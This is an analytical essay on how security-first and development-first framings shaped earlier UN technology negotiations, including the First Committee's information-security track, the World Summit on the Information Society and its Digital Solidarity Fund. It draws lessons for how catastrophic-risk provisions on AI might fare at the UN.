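# How Security and Development Framings Shaped Earlier UN Technology Forums, and What This Predicts for AI

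## Frames, negotiating groups and how a UN text is made

Governments brought satellites to the United Nations in the late 1950s, genetically modified organisms in the 1990s, the internet in the early 2000s and artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s. Each time, some states presented the technology first as a danger to limit, and others first as a benefit that poorer countries lacked and ought to share. They often agreed on the facts but disagreed about what the negotiation was for, and the answer affected which body took up the matter, what governments were asked to do in the final text and whether anyone paid for it. These earlier disputes matter now because UN negotiators have to decide what to do about catastrophic-risk provisions for AI, meaning any part of an international text or mandate aimed at preventing very large-scale harm, from a mention in a preamble to inspection.

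### What a frame does

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman gave the usual definition: to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". He listed four functions of a frame: it defines a problem, diagnoses its cause, passes moral judgment and suggests a remedy. The American "cold war" frame did all four when news reports treated a foreign civil war as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended support for the other side.

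A handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable AI models, and this fact can be framed in terms of security or development. A security-first sentence might read, "A few companies are racing to release models that could cause disaster anywhere, which is reckless, and governments should set limits and check that companies obey them." A development-first sentence might read, "A few rich countries are keeping the best models to themselves, which is unjust, and governments should share the technology and pay for training in its use."

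| Function | Security-first | Development-first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | Disaster could strike anywhere | Most countries lack the technology |
| Cause | Companies are racing | Rich countries keep it to themselves |
| Judgment | Reckless | Unjust |
| Remedy | Limits and checks | Sharing and paid training |

Both sentences could be true. A delegation could accept every factual claim in the other side's version and still fight for its own to govern the text, because the first leaves out access and the second leaves out accidents. Entman thought such omissions may matter as much as what a frame includes. He also distinguished challenging a dominant frame from merely adding scattered facts that conflict with it. A paragraph on catastrophic risk is a scattered fact if the text's problem, cause and remedy all concern access. Somebody may find it useful to cite later, but it does not change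 the frame.

Entman relied on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show how framing changes people's choices. They asked people to pick a program against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose the one certain to save 200. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 22 percent chose the same one, now worded as 400 people dying. This psychological effect is probably weaker among diplomats, who have instructions from their capitals and weeks to read the text. At the UN, much of a frame's effect comes through procedure instead.

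### Keeping questions out, and forcing them in

Agenda-setting is the power to decide which questions a body takes up and which it never considers. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this point in 1962 against colleagues who measured power by watching who won decisions. They argued that someone may already have limited those decisions to safe issues, by appealing to prevailing values or by using institutions and rules. A UN mandate can do this in a few words. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the AI governance draft a General Assembly committee approved in November 2026 concerned non-military uses. Wording of that kind excludes weapons from discussion before anyone has proposed a rule about them.

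When a UN text omits a subject, it is hard to prove that a coalition blocked it, since it may be that nobody cared about the subject. Better evidence than the omission itself is that a state proposed including the subject and failed, or that the subject came up soon afterwards in another forum.

Securitization works in the opposite direction, by pushing an issue onto the agenda as a matter of survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they turned from asking which threats are real to asking how people construct an issue as a threat in any of five sectors (military, environmental, economic, societal and political). People do this through speech, and E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* describes a speaker trying to convince an audience to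 lift an issue above ordinary politics. A delegate who calls AI a threat to human survival therefore securitizes it only if other governments accept the claim.

Security-first framing is broader and milder than securitization. A state can ask for rules on laboratory accidents without declaring an emergency, and most security-first proposals that reach the UN are for a working group or a set of rules.

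### From mandate to adopted text

The UN Secretariat uses "mandate" to mean almost any instruction it receives. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) counts more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946 as sources of mandates. For a technology forum, the mandate is the resolution or decision that defines what the forum may discuss and produce.

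At the start of each yearly session, the Assembly divides its agenda between the plenary and six Main Committees, all of which include every member state. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, and the Second handles economic questions, including development. The Fourth's subjects include the peaceful uses of outer space, but weapons in space go to the First. A state can submit a draft only under a specific agenda item, so the choice of item and committee already favors one framing of the technology.

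Usually a member state writes the first version. For larger texts, the President of the General Assembly may appoint ambassadors as facilitators, who consult everyone and then circulate a "zero draft". IISD's *Zero Draft Resolutions on ECOSOC HLPF Review Available* (2026) describes a typical case, a review of the UN's Economic and Social Council and its forum on sustainable development. The facilitators began with a paper listing possible elements, held two rounds of informal consultations and then produced nine pages of draft text. Written comments were due three days after they presented it. Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, since everyone else has to ask for changes.

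Facilitators seldom draft a text from scratch. Trainers at UNITAR, the UN's institute for training diplomats, tell them to build the zero draft from "agreed language", which is wording that states have accepted before. UN editors tell sponsors of a recurring resolution to download and edit the last adopted version, and to flag even the punctuation that negotiators fought over. The first UN text on a technology can therefore matter far more than its legal weight suggests, because a frame that gets into it becomes the default in later texts and opponents must work to remove it.

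Countries can still contest language they have agreed before, though. *The 2026 drugs ‘omnibus’ resolution* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the United States forced a vote on a recurring drugs resolution because it contained previously agreed wording on gender and on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

Negotiators then go through the draft passage by passage, putting square brackets around words they cannot agree on and returning to them at the next reading. By convention, nobody reopens a passage that the room has provisionally accepted, but delegates reserve final judgment until they can see the whole text. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions* illustrates this process with a humorous, invented resolution promoting Swiss chocolate. The EU and the developing countries both want to delete "Swiss", and the developing countries propose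 an extra paragraph on what chocolate does for cocoa farmers in poorer countries. Their proposal is a fair illustration of how a development frame enters a text about something else.

A phrase's effect also depends on where it appears in a resolution. In the opening preamble, states recall, note and recognize things, and drafters tolerate some vagueness. The numbered operative paragraphs contain what the states have decided. "Recognizing the risk of serious accidents" in the preamble commits nobody to act, while an operative paragraph that requests a yearly report on such accidents gives the Secretariat a task. Even operative paragraphs rarely bind governments. UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020) treats Assembly resolutions as recommendations to states, except on payments to the UN's budgets.

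### Consensus and the vote

Consensus means adoption without a vote because no state present formally objects. States can join a consensus and still put reservations on record. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to Assembly procedure, points out that one formal objection can block consensus, and that many delegations use this to extract concessions. Where the rules allow voting, however, if the holdout pushes too far, the majority can call a vote and withdraw the concessions it had offered, including those to third parties, which will displease them.

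Votes were long the exception in the General Assembly. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* estimates that the Assembly adopts roughly 80 percent of its resolutions by consensus, but that estimate is out of date. In December 2025 the Assembly took recorded votes on all 41 resolutions from its Second Committee, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. In October 2026 it voted 153 to 3 for a declaration on pandemics that it had been due to adopt by consensus the month before, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). Some drafts still pass without a vote, including three of the twelve that the Second Committee approved in one sitting in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026).

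A majority that outvotes a few objectors gets its preferred text but may lose their compliance, because a state that opposed a recommendation has less reason to follow it. When only a few countries can build a technology, the objector may be the state whose conduct the text was meant to change.

### The groups

Laatikainen and Smith observe in *The Multilateral Politics of UN Diplomacy* that diplomats often work in groups, and that scholars have written little about these groups compared with what they have written about rising powers.

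The Group of 77 and China (G77), the main negotiating coalition of developing countries, is the largest group relevant here, with more than 130 members. Its chair rotates yearly and submits drafts on behalf of all members. In 2025 Iraq, as chair, submitted a text against unilateral economic sanctions, which the Second Committee adopted by 123 votes to 15 with 39 abstentions, according to the UN record of the committee's work. A united G77 could win any simple majority of the 193 member states and could just reach the two-thirds that the Assembly requires on peace and security or the budget, but the group is often divided. The AI governance draft of November 2026 passed with 79 votes, so at least fifty G77 members did not vote for it.

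The European Union's 27 members coordinate their positions across UN business. The US-aligned group is called JUSCANZ, after its original members Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and now includes other states outside the EU and the G77. Its alignment with the United States has become loose. When the Assembly voted in December 2025 on information and communications technologies for sustainable development, 181 states voted in favor and only Argentina joined the United States in voting against.

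According to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*, developing countries coordinate through the G77 on everything in the Second Committee and in the Fifth, which handles the budget, but through the Non-Aligned Movement on disarmament and Fourth Committee business. The Movement is a group of about 120 states that stand formally outside the major power blocs, and its membership overlaps heavily with the G77's. This division matters for framing because moving a technology from one committee to another changes which organization speaks for developing countries, and probably which diplomats do the work.

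### What a negotiation can produce

The possible results run from words on paper to people with the right to enter a factory.

| Form | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | States shared aims | The 2026 declaration on pandemics |
| Discussion forum | Brings governments, and sometimes others, together regularly | High-level Political Forum on Sustainable Development |
| Expert panel | Assesses evidence and reports on it | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
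| Voluntary guidelines | Offer a standard that states may follow | UN principles for consumer product safety |
| Fund | Pays for projects | UN Peacebuilding Fund: over $116 million for 32 countries and territories in 2024 |
| Treaty | Binds the states that join it | Accra Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents |
| Inspectorate | Checks compliance on site | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons: over 5,000 industrial facilities inspected |

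The figures in the table come from the United Nations mandate review. The table runs roughly from the least to the most demanding for states, but this order is a poor guide to value. A ministry with no engineers may gain more from a modest fund than from a treaty, and a treaty on a technology does little if the countries that make the technology don't join.

Judging who prevailed therefore takes more than reading the title of the final document. Four measures cover most of it:

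- the mandate, meaning what the forum may discuss and produce;
- the operative text, meaning what states decided or asked for;
- the powers of the resulting body, meaning whether it can only talk or can also set rules, collect reports or inspect;
- the money, meaning who pays, how much, and whether the payment is an obligation.

These can point to different winners because different people settle them at different times. A summit may set the mandate years before a committee drafts the rules. Funding follows a separate process. The Assembly may not vote on a resolution that involves spending until its Fifth Committee has had the chance to state the effect on the budget, and donors decide what to fund beyond the regular budget. In 2024, more than 15 percent of Assembly resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", a phrase over four times as common as in 2000. The World Summit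 on the Information Society of 2003 and 2005 is the classic technology case of a development mandate without development funding.

Suppose security-minded states obtain a mandate to examine severe AI accidents. After long bargaining, the operative paragraphs mostly request capacity-building, meaning help with skills, institutions, equipment or money so that a country can use and govern a technology. The new body has no budget, meets once a year and publishes a summary. Although the mandate reflects the security frame and the text mostly reflects the development frame, neither side has gained a body that can act or the money to pay for one.

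### Where the two labels mislead

"Security" covers at least two worries. One is state security, which concerns attack, espionage and arms races. The other is protection from accidents, which English speakers more often call safety. A government may want strict rules on the escape of modified organisms but have no interest in limiting weapons, or the reverse. Both worries count as security-first framing because both present the technology first as a source of serious harm. But they attract different supporters and belong in different committees, so it helps to ask in each case who is at risk and from what.

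The other difficulty is that a third frame, such as trade or human rights, often decides the outcome. In July 2026 the United States and Israel cast the only votes against a declaration on urban development. Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026) lists the American objections to wording on sanctions, concessional finance, technology transfer, climate change and gender. The objections on finance and technology transfer fit a dispute over development, but the objection on gender does not. Nor does the campaign described in Human Rights Watch's *US Tries but Fails to Dilute UN Human Rights Resolutions* (2026), in which American diplomats tried to weaken references to the rights of women and girls, to sexual orientation and to the International Criminal Court. A provision on technological risk can fail because of a dispute over another paragraph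 in the same text, and the vote count alone will not show this.

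## Sending security questions to a separate committee: information security

When a dispute over one paragraph can block a whole text, negotiators can move that paragraph to another forum. Governments did this with the internet. From 1998 they discussed attacks on computer networks in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. From 2001 they prepared a summit, focused mainly on development, on the "information society", meaning the spread of computers and telecommunications through ordinary life. Delegates to the First Committee mostly work on weapons, while many of those at the summit came from telecommunications ministries. Neither group had to persuade the other that its framing was right, because the choice of forum had already determined which framing applied.

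### A resolution in the disarmament committee

Russia introduced its draft resolution on information security on 28 October 1998, one of eight texts introduced that morning (United Nations, *Texts Address, Among Others, Information Security, Security Assurances to Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*, 1998). The session's main arguments were about nuclear testing and disarmament, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The committee approved the Russian text without a vote (United Nations, 1998).

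Russia wanted an opening for binding law, so its draft asked governments whether the UN should develop "international legal regimes" to secure networks and combat information crime. According to the PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, a chapter from a Russian policy institute, several mainly Western countries objected, including the United States, and the text could pass by consensus only after "international principles" replaced "legal regimes". The softer wording appears in resolution 53/70, which the General Assembly adopted on 4 December 1998 and published as *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999).

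The resolution mentions development only in its preamble, where the Assembly welcomed the opportunities that the new technologies offered and recalled a 1996 conference in South Africa on the information society and development. The operative paragraphs contain nothing about access. The Assembly used them to call on states to consider threats to information security, invite their views on definitions and possible principles, request a report, and put the item on the following year's agenda.

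That last instruction probably mattered most, because it gave Russia a standing agenda item in a committee that normally dealt with security. The Assembly passed a new resolution under that item every year, and by 2003 Russia could quote five such resolutions as agreed language.

### Why states change venues

In *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2009) describes "regime shifting" as a strategy in which states and other groups move an issue from one international body to another that suits them better. They can do this when several bodies deal with the same subject.

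Intellectual property is the standard example. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, in force since 1995, requires members to protect patents and copyrights. Many developing countries disliked its terms but had little hope of changing them in trade negotiations. Together with sympathetic campaign groups, they raised the same questions in bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. There they could obtain new treaties, declarations and reinterpretations of existing agreements, which they could then cite against the trade rules.

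A state that moves an issue to a new forum doesn't have to defeat its opponents in the old one, but those opponents may ignore what the new forum produces.

Russia's move in 1998 fits this pattern only loosely, because there was no treaty on network security between states for it to escape, and it was choosing a first venue. The United States took its own initiative, Resolution 57/239 of December 2002, through the Second Committee, which handles economic questions. The resolution called for a "global culture of cybersecurity" in which companies and individual users would share the work of protecting networks with governments. So before the summit met, network security had already been described in two ways at the UN, by Russia chiefly as a matter of what states might do to each other, and by the United States as a matter of crime and badly protected systems.

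### What Russia asked of the summit

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. In *The World Summit on the Information Society*, Bendrath and Jørgensen (2006), who took part in the summit as civil society representatives, recall that security was a key issue for both the United States and Russia during the "war on terrorism". USINFO (2003), an American government news service, listed security as the third major US priority for Geneva. The US and Russian governments disagreed over law.

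On 31 May 2003 the Russian Federation (2003) proposed two additions to the draft Declaration of Principles. In the first, it cited the five Assembly resolutions, warned that information and communication technologies (ICTs) could damage the security of states "in both the civil and military spheres", and called for a multilateral study of threats and of measures to limit them. In the second, it proposed that "all interested States" negotiate a settlement when a use of ICTs affected national sovereignty and existing international law did not cover it. That wording left out the companies and civil society groups that the UN had invited to the summit.

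In a companion paper on the draft Action Plan, the Russian Federation (2003) went further and asked governments to examine the possibility of an international convention on network security "in the long term". Russia had failed to get "legal regimes" into resolution 53/70, and less than five years later it asked a development summit for much the same thing.

WSIS (2003) compiled governments' comments on the draft's security section, which contained a sentence about coordinating ICT security "in both civil and military fields". The United States favored a common approach to cybersecurity but did not want the summit to call for a "global instrument". Japan proposed replacing "civil and military fields" with a reference to private and public sector activities, which would have removed the mention of the military. Israel wanted to change "must be coordinated" to "may be coordinated". The European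 Union asked for a balance between security, privacy and open trade.

Brazil objected on development grounds. It proposed a paragraph under which wider security concerns "should not override the development-oriented focus" of the summit's subject. In another paragraph, it asked that each country's share of responsibility for securing cyberspace depend on its level of development, because poorer countries had little money even for telemedicine or online education.

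Ethiopia came closest to joining the security and development frames. It warned that poor countries could become "cyber crime paradises" and asked for mechanisms to help them adopt the security technology that rich countries produced. This request for both protection and access did not fit well in either venue, because the First Committee had no aid to give and donors at the summit were already resisting a new fund for much more basic needs.

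Civil society groups resisted the security language because they expected governments to use it to justify surveillance. In September 2003 they complained that security interests were "overstated at the expense of the rights of individuals", according to *3rd Prepcom for UN Summit on Information Society* (2003), a report from the Latin American news agency ALAI. IPS quoted a privacy campaigner at the preparatory talks as saying, "We don't need a culture of security", a criticism aimed more at the American vocabulary than the Russian. In a joint statement in November, which appears in ALAI's *Civil Society Statement at the End of the Preparatory Process* (2003), the groups complained of the "fear and security paranoia of the past two years".

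As Bendrath and Jørgensen explain the argument behind the groups' slogans, "security" could mean protection from war or crime, reliable networks, data that thieves cannot reach, or a person's safety from state surveillance. A measure that protects against war or crime may make people less safe from surveillance. The groups proposed to open the security section with a paragraph on privacy, but no delegation in the drafting group would insist on it. The European Union, Switzerland, Brazil, Australia and a few others got privacy into the Declaration, but in a subordinate place.

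### What survived in the Geneva Declaration

By 13 June 2003, WSIS's *Draft Declaration of Principles* (2003) contained the Russian additions as paragraphs 35C and 35D and Brazil's objection as paragraph 37A. Russia lost ground in the negotiations over the next five months. The draft of 14 November, WSIS's *A new text of the Draft Declaration of principles* (2003), dropped the sovereignty clause from the security section. It kept the warning about threats to states, but negotiators had put the warning's last words, "in both civil and military fields", in square brackets.

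Governments then dropped those words and adopted the American phrase about a global culture of cybersecurity in paragraph 35 of the final Declaration, published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that organized the summit. They added that this culture must take account of each country's level of development and "respect the development-oriented aspects of the Information Society". Each condition resembles one of Brazil's two proposals.

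Paragraph 36 contains what was left of Russia's text. It repeats the warning about uses of ICTs that are "inconsistent with the objectives of maintaining international stability and security", a phrase from resolution 53/70. Russia had wanted governments to examine the threats and consider measures against them, but in the adopted text they only "support the activities of the United Nations" to prevent such uses. The obvious activity of that kind was the First Committee's, so the summit in effect sent the question back to the committee where Russia had first raised it, and the Plan of Action included no convention.

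Russia tried again on 15 November 2004 with a proposal for the opening of the Tunis text (Russian Federation, 2004). This time it left out the military sphere and the convention. It praised a new group of experts under the First Committee, called for better international legal rules and repeated the sovereignty clause almost unchanged. In the Tunis Commitment of 2005, governments renewed their warning about criminal and terrorist uses and again deferred to development aims. They did not set up negotiations on how states should behave.

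### The expert groups and the permanent mechanism

The group that Russia had praised ended in 2005 without a report. Its members could not agree on whether existing international law was sufficient for military uses of ICTs, or on whether harmful content was a threat in the same way as harmful code. All but one of the First Committee's later groups produced a report.

| Years | Body | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
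| 2004–05 | Expert group | No report |
| 2009–10 | Expert group | Consensus report |
| 2012–13 | Expert group | Agreement that international law applies |
| 2014–15 | Expert group | Voluntary norms for states |
| 2016–17 | Expert group | No report |
| 2019–21 | Expert group | Consensus report |
| 2019–21 | Open-ended group | Consensus report |
| 2021–25 | Open-ended group | Agreement on a permanent mechanism |

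The expert groups were small, growing from 15 states to 25, and met behind closed doors. Their most substantial report came in 2015. In the PIR Center's summary, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts with ICTs, deliberately damage critical infrastructure, or interfere with each other's computer emergency teams. These norms were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. Russia accepted them but kept asking for a treaty.

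The next group failed in 2017 because its members disagreed about how international law applies, particularly on self-defense and the laws of war. Cuba objected publicly that wording on these subjects would legitimize military action in cyberspace. In 2018 the Assembly created two bodies for the same subject: another expert group, which the United States wanted, and an open-ended working group, which Russia wanted and every member state could join. Both groups reported by consensus in 2021 and built on the norms of 2015, which avoided the real risk of two rival sets of rules.

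A second open-ended group worked until July 2025. Its most practical product was a global directory of contacts, launched in 2024, which technical and diplomatic officials can use to find their counterparts in other countries during an incident. The group also agreed that a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, should replace it, so that states would no longer have to negotiate a new mandate every few years. States agreed to hold the mechanism's organizational session by March 2026. Under the plan, it will have a yearly plenary, a review conference every five years and two thematic groups, one of them devoted to capacity-building.

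Russia had sought a permanent body and got one. This track's mandate has put security first from the beginning. The security framing has had less influence on the other measures, because the norms are voluntary and the new mechanism can only discuss and recommend, with no assured funding for projects. A state that attacks another's power grid does not face UN inspection or an automatic penalty.

### Dubai and the cybercrime convention

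Information security also came up again in two other forums. One was the World Conference on International Telecommunications, which the ITU held in Dubai in December 2012 to revise a 1988 treaty on matters such as how telephone companies in different countries connect and pay each other. Russia and several allies wanted to extend the treaty to the internet. They did not get most of what they asked for, but the final text included articles on network security and spam. A majority also voted to add a line recognizing states' right of access to international telecommunication services, which appealed to countries under sanctions.

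Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did, including Russia, China, Brazil and most Arab and African states. The United States, the members of the European Union, Japan and India were among the 55 that did not sign. American and European delegates feared that governments would use the articles on security and spam to justify controlling content. Civil society groups had expressed a similar fear in Geneva.

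Russia also raised information security at the UN as a question of crime. This was regime shifting in the full sense, because a cybercrime treaty that Russia disliked already existed. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organization, had opened that treaty, the Budapest Convention, for signature in 2001. The PIR Center reports that Russia objected especially to Article 32, on access to computer data stored in another country, which it saw as a license for foreign intelligence services. In 2019 Russia persuaded the General Assembly to start work on a UN convention, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions. Most Western governments voted against it because they preferred to bring more countries into the Budapest Convention, but they then joined the drafting and worked to keep the text narrow.

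Russia's 2021 draft of the UN cybercrime convention would have created 23 types of offense, and the finished convention covers about ten, including illegal access to systems, fraud and sexual images of children. Negotiators left out extremism and terrorism after Western delegations and campaign groups objected that the terms had no agreed definition and that governments could use such articles against dissidents.

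The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. It gained 72 signatories in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia, China and the European Union but not the United States. Forty states must ratify the convention before it takes effect, and signing alone obliges a government to do little.

The cybercrime convention is still the only binding text that Russia has obtained from the UN in this field. Crime was an easier subject than state conduct because almost every government already prosecutes fraud and wants evidence from abroad. A treaty on cyberattacks would restrict what a government's own armed forces and intelligence services may do. The convention also provides for technical assistance to developing countries, so they get a benefit as well as new duties.

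### What the division gained and cost

Keeping the two tracks apart allowed each to reach agreement. The summit adopted its Declaration without first deciding what counts as an attack in cyberspace, a question the experts failed to agree on in 2005 and 2017. The First Committee's groups could write norms without deciding who would pay to connect rural schools.

The separation becomes a problem when one event belongs to both tracks. Suppose that malicious code from another state shuts down a poor country's electricity supply. The attack would go against the 2015 norms, but the body that wrote them had no money to help the country protect its grid or restore power. The ITU, which followed up the summit's work on network security, could offer technical advice but had no authority over the attacker. Neither body was responsible for both the harm and its prevention. The UN has similarly assigned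 peaceful and military uses of space to different bodies, and it limits its dialogue on AI to non-military uses.

Brazil's 2003 paragraph supports the view that this separation was a benefit. The summit was one of the few occasions when developing countries could make access to technology the main subject, and the governments most interested in security were powerful enough to take over the summit. The Dubai conference offers some support for this argument, because a text that covered both network security and access split the membership. However, members there disagreed mainly about state control of the internet, which might have split the conference even if the text had not combined the two subjects.

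The record of the Geneva talks suggests that sending security questions to a separate committee gave the development agenda real but limited protection. A month before the summit, civil society groups said in their statement that the two main obstacles to agreement were human rights and money for closing the digital divide. They listed security only among the further disputes, though they thought fear about it was adding to the political uncertainty. A negotiation on information warfare would have added another reason for deadlock, so Brazil was probably right to want it elsewhere. But moving it did nothing to resolve the dispute over money, and the summit ended with no firm commitment to fund the development agenda.

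Developing countries also lost some leverage over security. States that wanted norms against cyberattacks could get them in the First Committee without paying for anyone's defenses, so Ethiopia had nothing to bargain with when it made its request in 2003. States can now regularly raise such requests in the Global Mechanism's group on capacity-building, but they have not agreed on who will pay.

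## A development mandate without development money: the World Summit on the Information Society

The dispute over money that outlasted the Geneva talks stemmed from how the summit came about. In 1998, at an ITU conference in Minneapolis, Tunisia proposed a "world summit on the information society". Delegates passed the resolution without discussion on the last day, along with other proposals that nobody thought contentious and that the conference had not had time to debate. According to *Whose Summit?* (Souter, 2007), people involved said they had not expected a full UN summit. One remembered that most of them had pictured a fairly small meeting of telecommunications experts and selected heads of state.

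Other UN agencies liked the idea, especially UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. In December 2001 the General Assembly endorsed a full summit in resolution 56/183 and gave the ITU the leading role in organizing it. Many officials privately doubted that the summit would be worth its cost, but opposing it would have suggested that the information society was unimportant. The development-first framing made the summit easy to approve, and approving it committed nobody to spending money. The central UN did not fund the summit, so its organizers had to raise the money themselves.

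Governments held the summit in two parts because the UN could not choose between the Swiss and Tunisian offers to host it. The official explanation was that the Geneva meeting would settle principles and the Tunis meeting would put them into practice.

Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, told the Geneva meeting that most global conferences dealt with threats, whereas this one would consider "a new global asset". Souter thinks this was a handicap. Governments that face a problem argue about which solutions to rule out, but they write lists when asked how to use an opportunity. The ITU asked governments for ideas, and negotiators combined them into a Plan of Action with sixteen points on capacity-building alone. They did not rank the points or discuss their cost. The plan's ten targets for 2015 included connecting villages, schools and health centers, but negotiators did not define what counted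 as a connection.

In the Declaration of Principles, governments promised a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented Information Society". Peyer's *WSIS and the struggle to bridge the digital divide* reports that a July 2003 draft included a warning that market forces alone might deepen inequality within countries and widen the gap between rich and poor ones. Negotiators deleted the warning. They kept the problem that the development framing identified, the digital divide, but dropped one explanation of its cause. The remedies they adopted relied heavily on open markets and foreign investment.

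### Who came to the summit

The ITU sent its invitations to the ministries it normally dealt with, mostly ministries of communications. Diplomats led the negotiations, and their advisers came largely from those ministries, from telecommunications regulators and from the established national telephone companies. Few people came from ministries of finance, planning, health or education. One presidential adviser told Souter that the communications ministry had seen the summit as a way to build its prestige, and that the president's office had not thought the issues important enough to intervene.

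These delegations knew a great deal about networks and much less about how a clinic or village school might use one. They also had little say over their own governments' aid priorities. This weakened their requests for money.

A different host might not have changed this as much as Souter's interviewees believed. In a chapter of Drossou and Jensen's *Visions in Process II* (2005), the Indian researcher Anita Gurumurthy pointed out that telecommunications and information technology ministries handled the subject in most developing countries, while development departments lacked the skills to take it on. An invitation from the UN Development Programme (UNDP) might have gone to the same ministries. Some evidence supports Souter, though. When the UNDP organized a small task force on finance between the two summit meetings, many of its members came from mainstream development work, and their report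 was much closer to aid agencies' thinking than the summit's own texts were.

### The Digital Solidarity Fund

President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal proposed "digital solidarity" at a preparatory meeting in February 2003, according to ITU's *The Global Digital Solidarity Fund*. Wade was then coordinating work on ICTs for the New Partnership for Africa's Development, a program of African governments. His idea developed into a proposal for a new UN fund that would pay only for ICT infrastructure and applications. Many African governments and some other developing countries supported it. As Peyer describes it, Wade wanted rich and poor countries to share responsibility for closing the digital divide.

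Almost all donor governments opposed the fund, and they did so on development grounds. They wanted to put ICTs into existing health, education and agriculture programs instead of treating them as a separate sector. They thought private companies were already financing networks well enough, and feared that a special fund would take money from water, power, health and schools. They doubted that a new UN agency would spend the money better than existing ones. They also saw no demand for the fund from development ministries, or in the poverty reduction strategies that many of the poorest countries were negotiating.

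The last objection was partly a result of which ministries the ITU had invited, since those that might have shown such demand had mostly stayed away. But governments prepared their poverty strategies at home, so the invitations do not explain why so few of those strategies included much on ICTs.

The fund's supporters held out until the final minutes of the preparatory talks in Geneva. The Swiss chair then insisted on a compromise, and the supporters agreed to let a task force study whether the world needed such a fund. Their threat to block consensus was probably weak from the start, because by blocking it they would lose a declaration that put development first, which they wanted more than the donors did.

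On 12 December 2003, the last day of the Geneva meeting, Wade and the leaders of Geneva, Lyon and the Italian province of Turin set up their own Digital Solidarity Fund without waiting for the study. Lyon gave 368,000 euros and Geneva gave $395,000. Senegal, which had asked for help, gave more than either city, contributing $500,000.

The Task Force on Financial Mechanisms met only twice and relied mostly on consultants. It advised governments to make their markets attractive to private investors, which was close to the donors' position. But it also accepted that some remote areas and some kinds of infrastructure would need public or international money, because private companies would not pay for them. It barely endorsed the fund itself.

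In early February 2005, at a regional meeting in Accra, the World Bank and the European Commission agreed to support regional ICT infrastructure in Africa. According to Souter, this agreement was critical to the settlement that followed. Donors and development banks had largely stopped financing such infrastructure in the early 1990s, and he thought the agreement might be the start of a change of mind. So African governments gave up a UN fund but gained support for infrastructure, with the World Bank and the Commission keeping control of their own spending.

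Later that month in Geneva, negotiators settled the text on finance. EU ministers had just declared that a new UN fund "would not be an effective instrument for closing the digital divide", and only took note of the one the cities had founded. UN News (2005) reported agreement on a fund that would seek "new voluntary sources of 'solidarity' finance" and complement existing mechanisms. An earlier draft had governments "support" the fund, but in the Tunis Agenda, one of the summit's two final documents, they only "welcome" it. *Evolution of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)* (Kapya and Jaston, 2017) records that world leaders used the same verb at the General Assembly that September and encouraged voluntary contributions.

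### The fund's income and its end

The fund formally opened in March 2005 as a foundation in Geneva. In the weeks around its launch, six more African governments offered a total of about 2 million euros. France offered 300,000 euros and was the only rich country whose national government was on the ITU's list of new contributors. Several European cities and regions also pledged money.

For regular income, the founders relied on a voluntary rule called the Geneva Principle. A public body that adopted it would require companies that won its contracts for ICT equipment or services to pay 1 percent of the contract's value to the fund out of their profit. The city of Geneva applied the rule from January 2005, but few others followed, according to the *Rapport du Conseil d'Etat au Grand Conseil sur le postulat Jean Martin* (2009) by the government of Vaud, a Swiss canton that had considered joining.

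By April 2009 contributors had given the fund about 6 million euros, a substantial part of it from developing countries, and it had almost run out of cash. This account comes from Daniel Pimienta, a member of the fund's board, who was appealing to civil society groups for help. To raise 6 million euros through the 1 percent rule alone, public bodies would have had to apply it to contracts worth 600 million.

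The fund also spent badly. The Vaud report includes a local politician's question citing *Le Temps*, which reported that 80 percent of the fund's income went on running costs such as salaries and travel. Geiger (2009), replying to Pimienta in *Digital Solidarity Fund in risk of disappearing*, blamed the decision to set up a private foundation in Geneva that paid Swiss salaries. In January 2009 the board met in Bamako, dropped the 1 percent rule, ordered an audit and suspended the secretariat's work. The fund closed later that year.

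Its failure gave some support to donors' doubts that a new body would use money well, but it is weak evidence against Wade's original proposal. Nobody ever tried a UN fund with regular government contributions, which would not have had to spend years persuading town councils to change their purchasing rules.

### Who gained influence

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society organizations, commissioned Souter's study to find out whether developing countries and civil society had gained influence. Souter and a colleague, Abiodun Jagun, observed the four-year summit process without trying to affect it. They used questionnaires and short interviews at meetings in the second phase. After the Tunis summit, Souter held about forty interviews, each an hour long, with officials, diplomats, business people and campaigners. Independent experts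 added case studies of Bangladesh, Ecuador, Ethiopia, India and Kenya.

This design is good for learning how the negotiations worked but less good for measuring their effects, because the interviews ended in March 2006, four months after the summit. Souter also promised not to attribute comments to individuals, so readers cannot tell how many complaints came from donors who had never wanted a summit.

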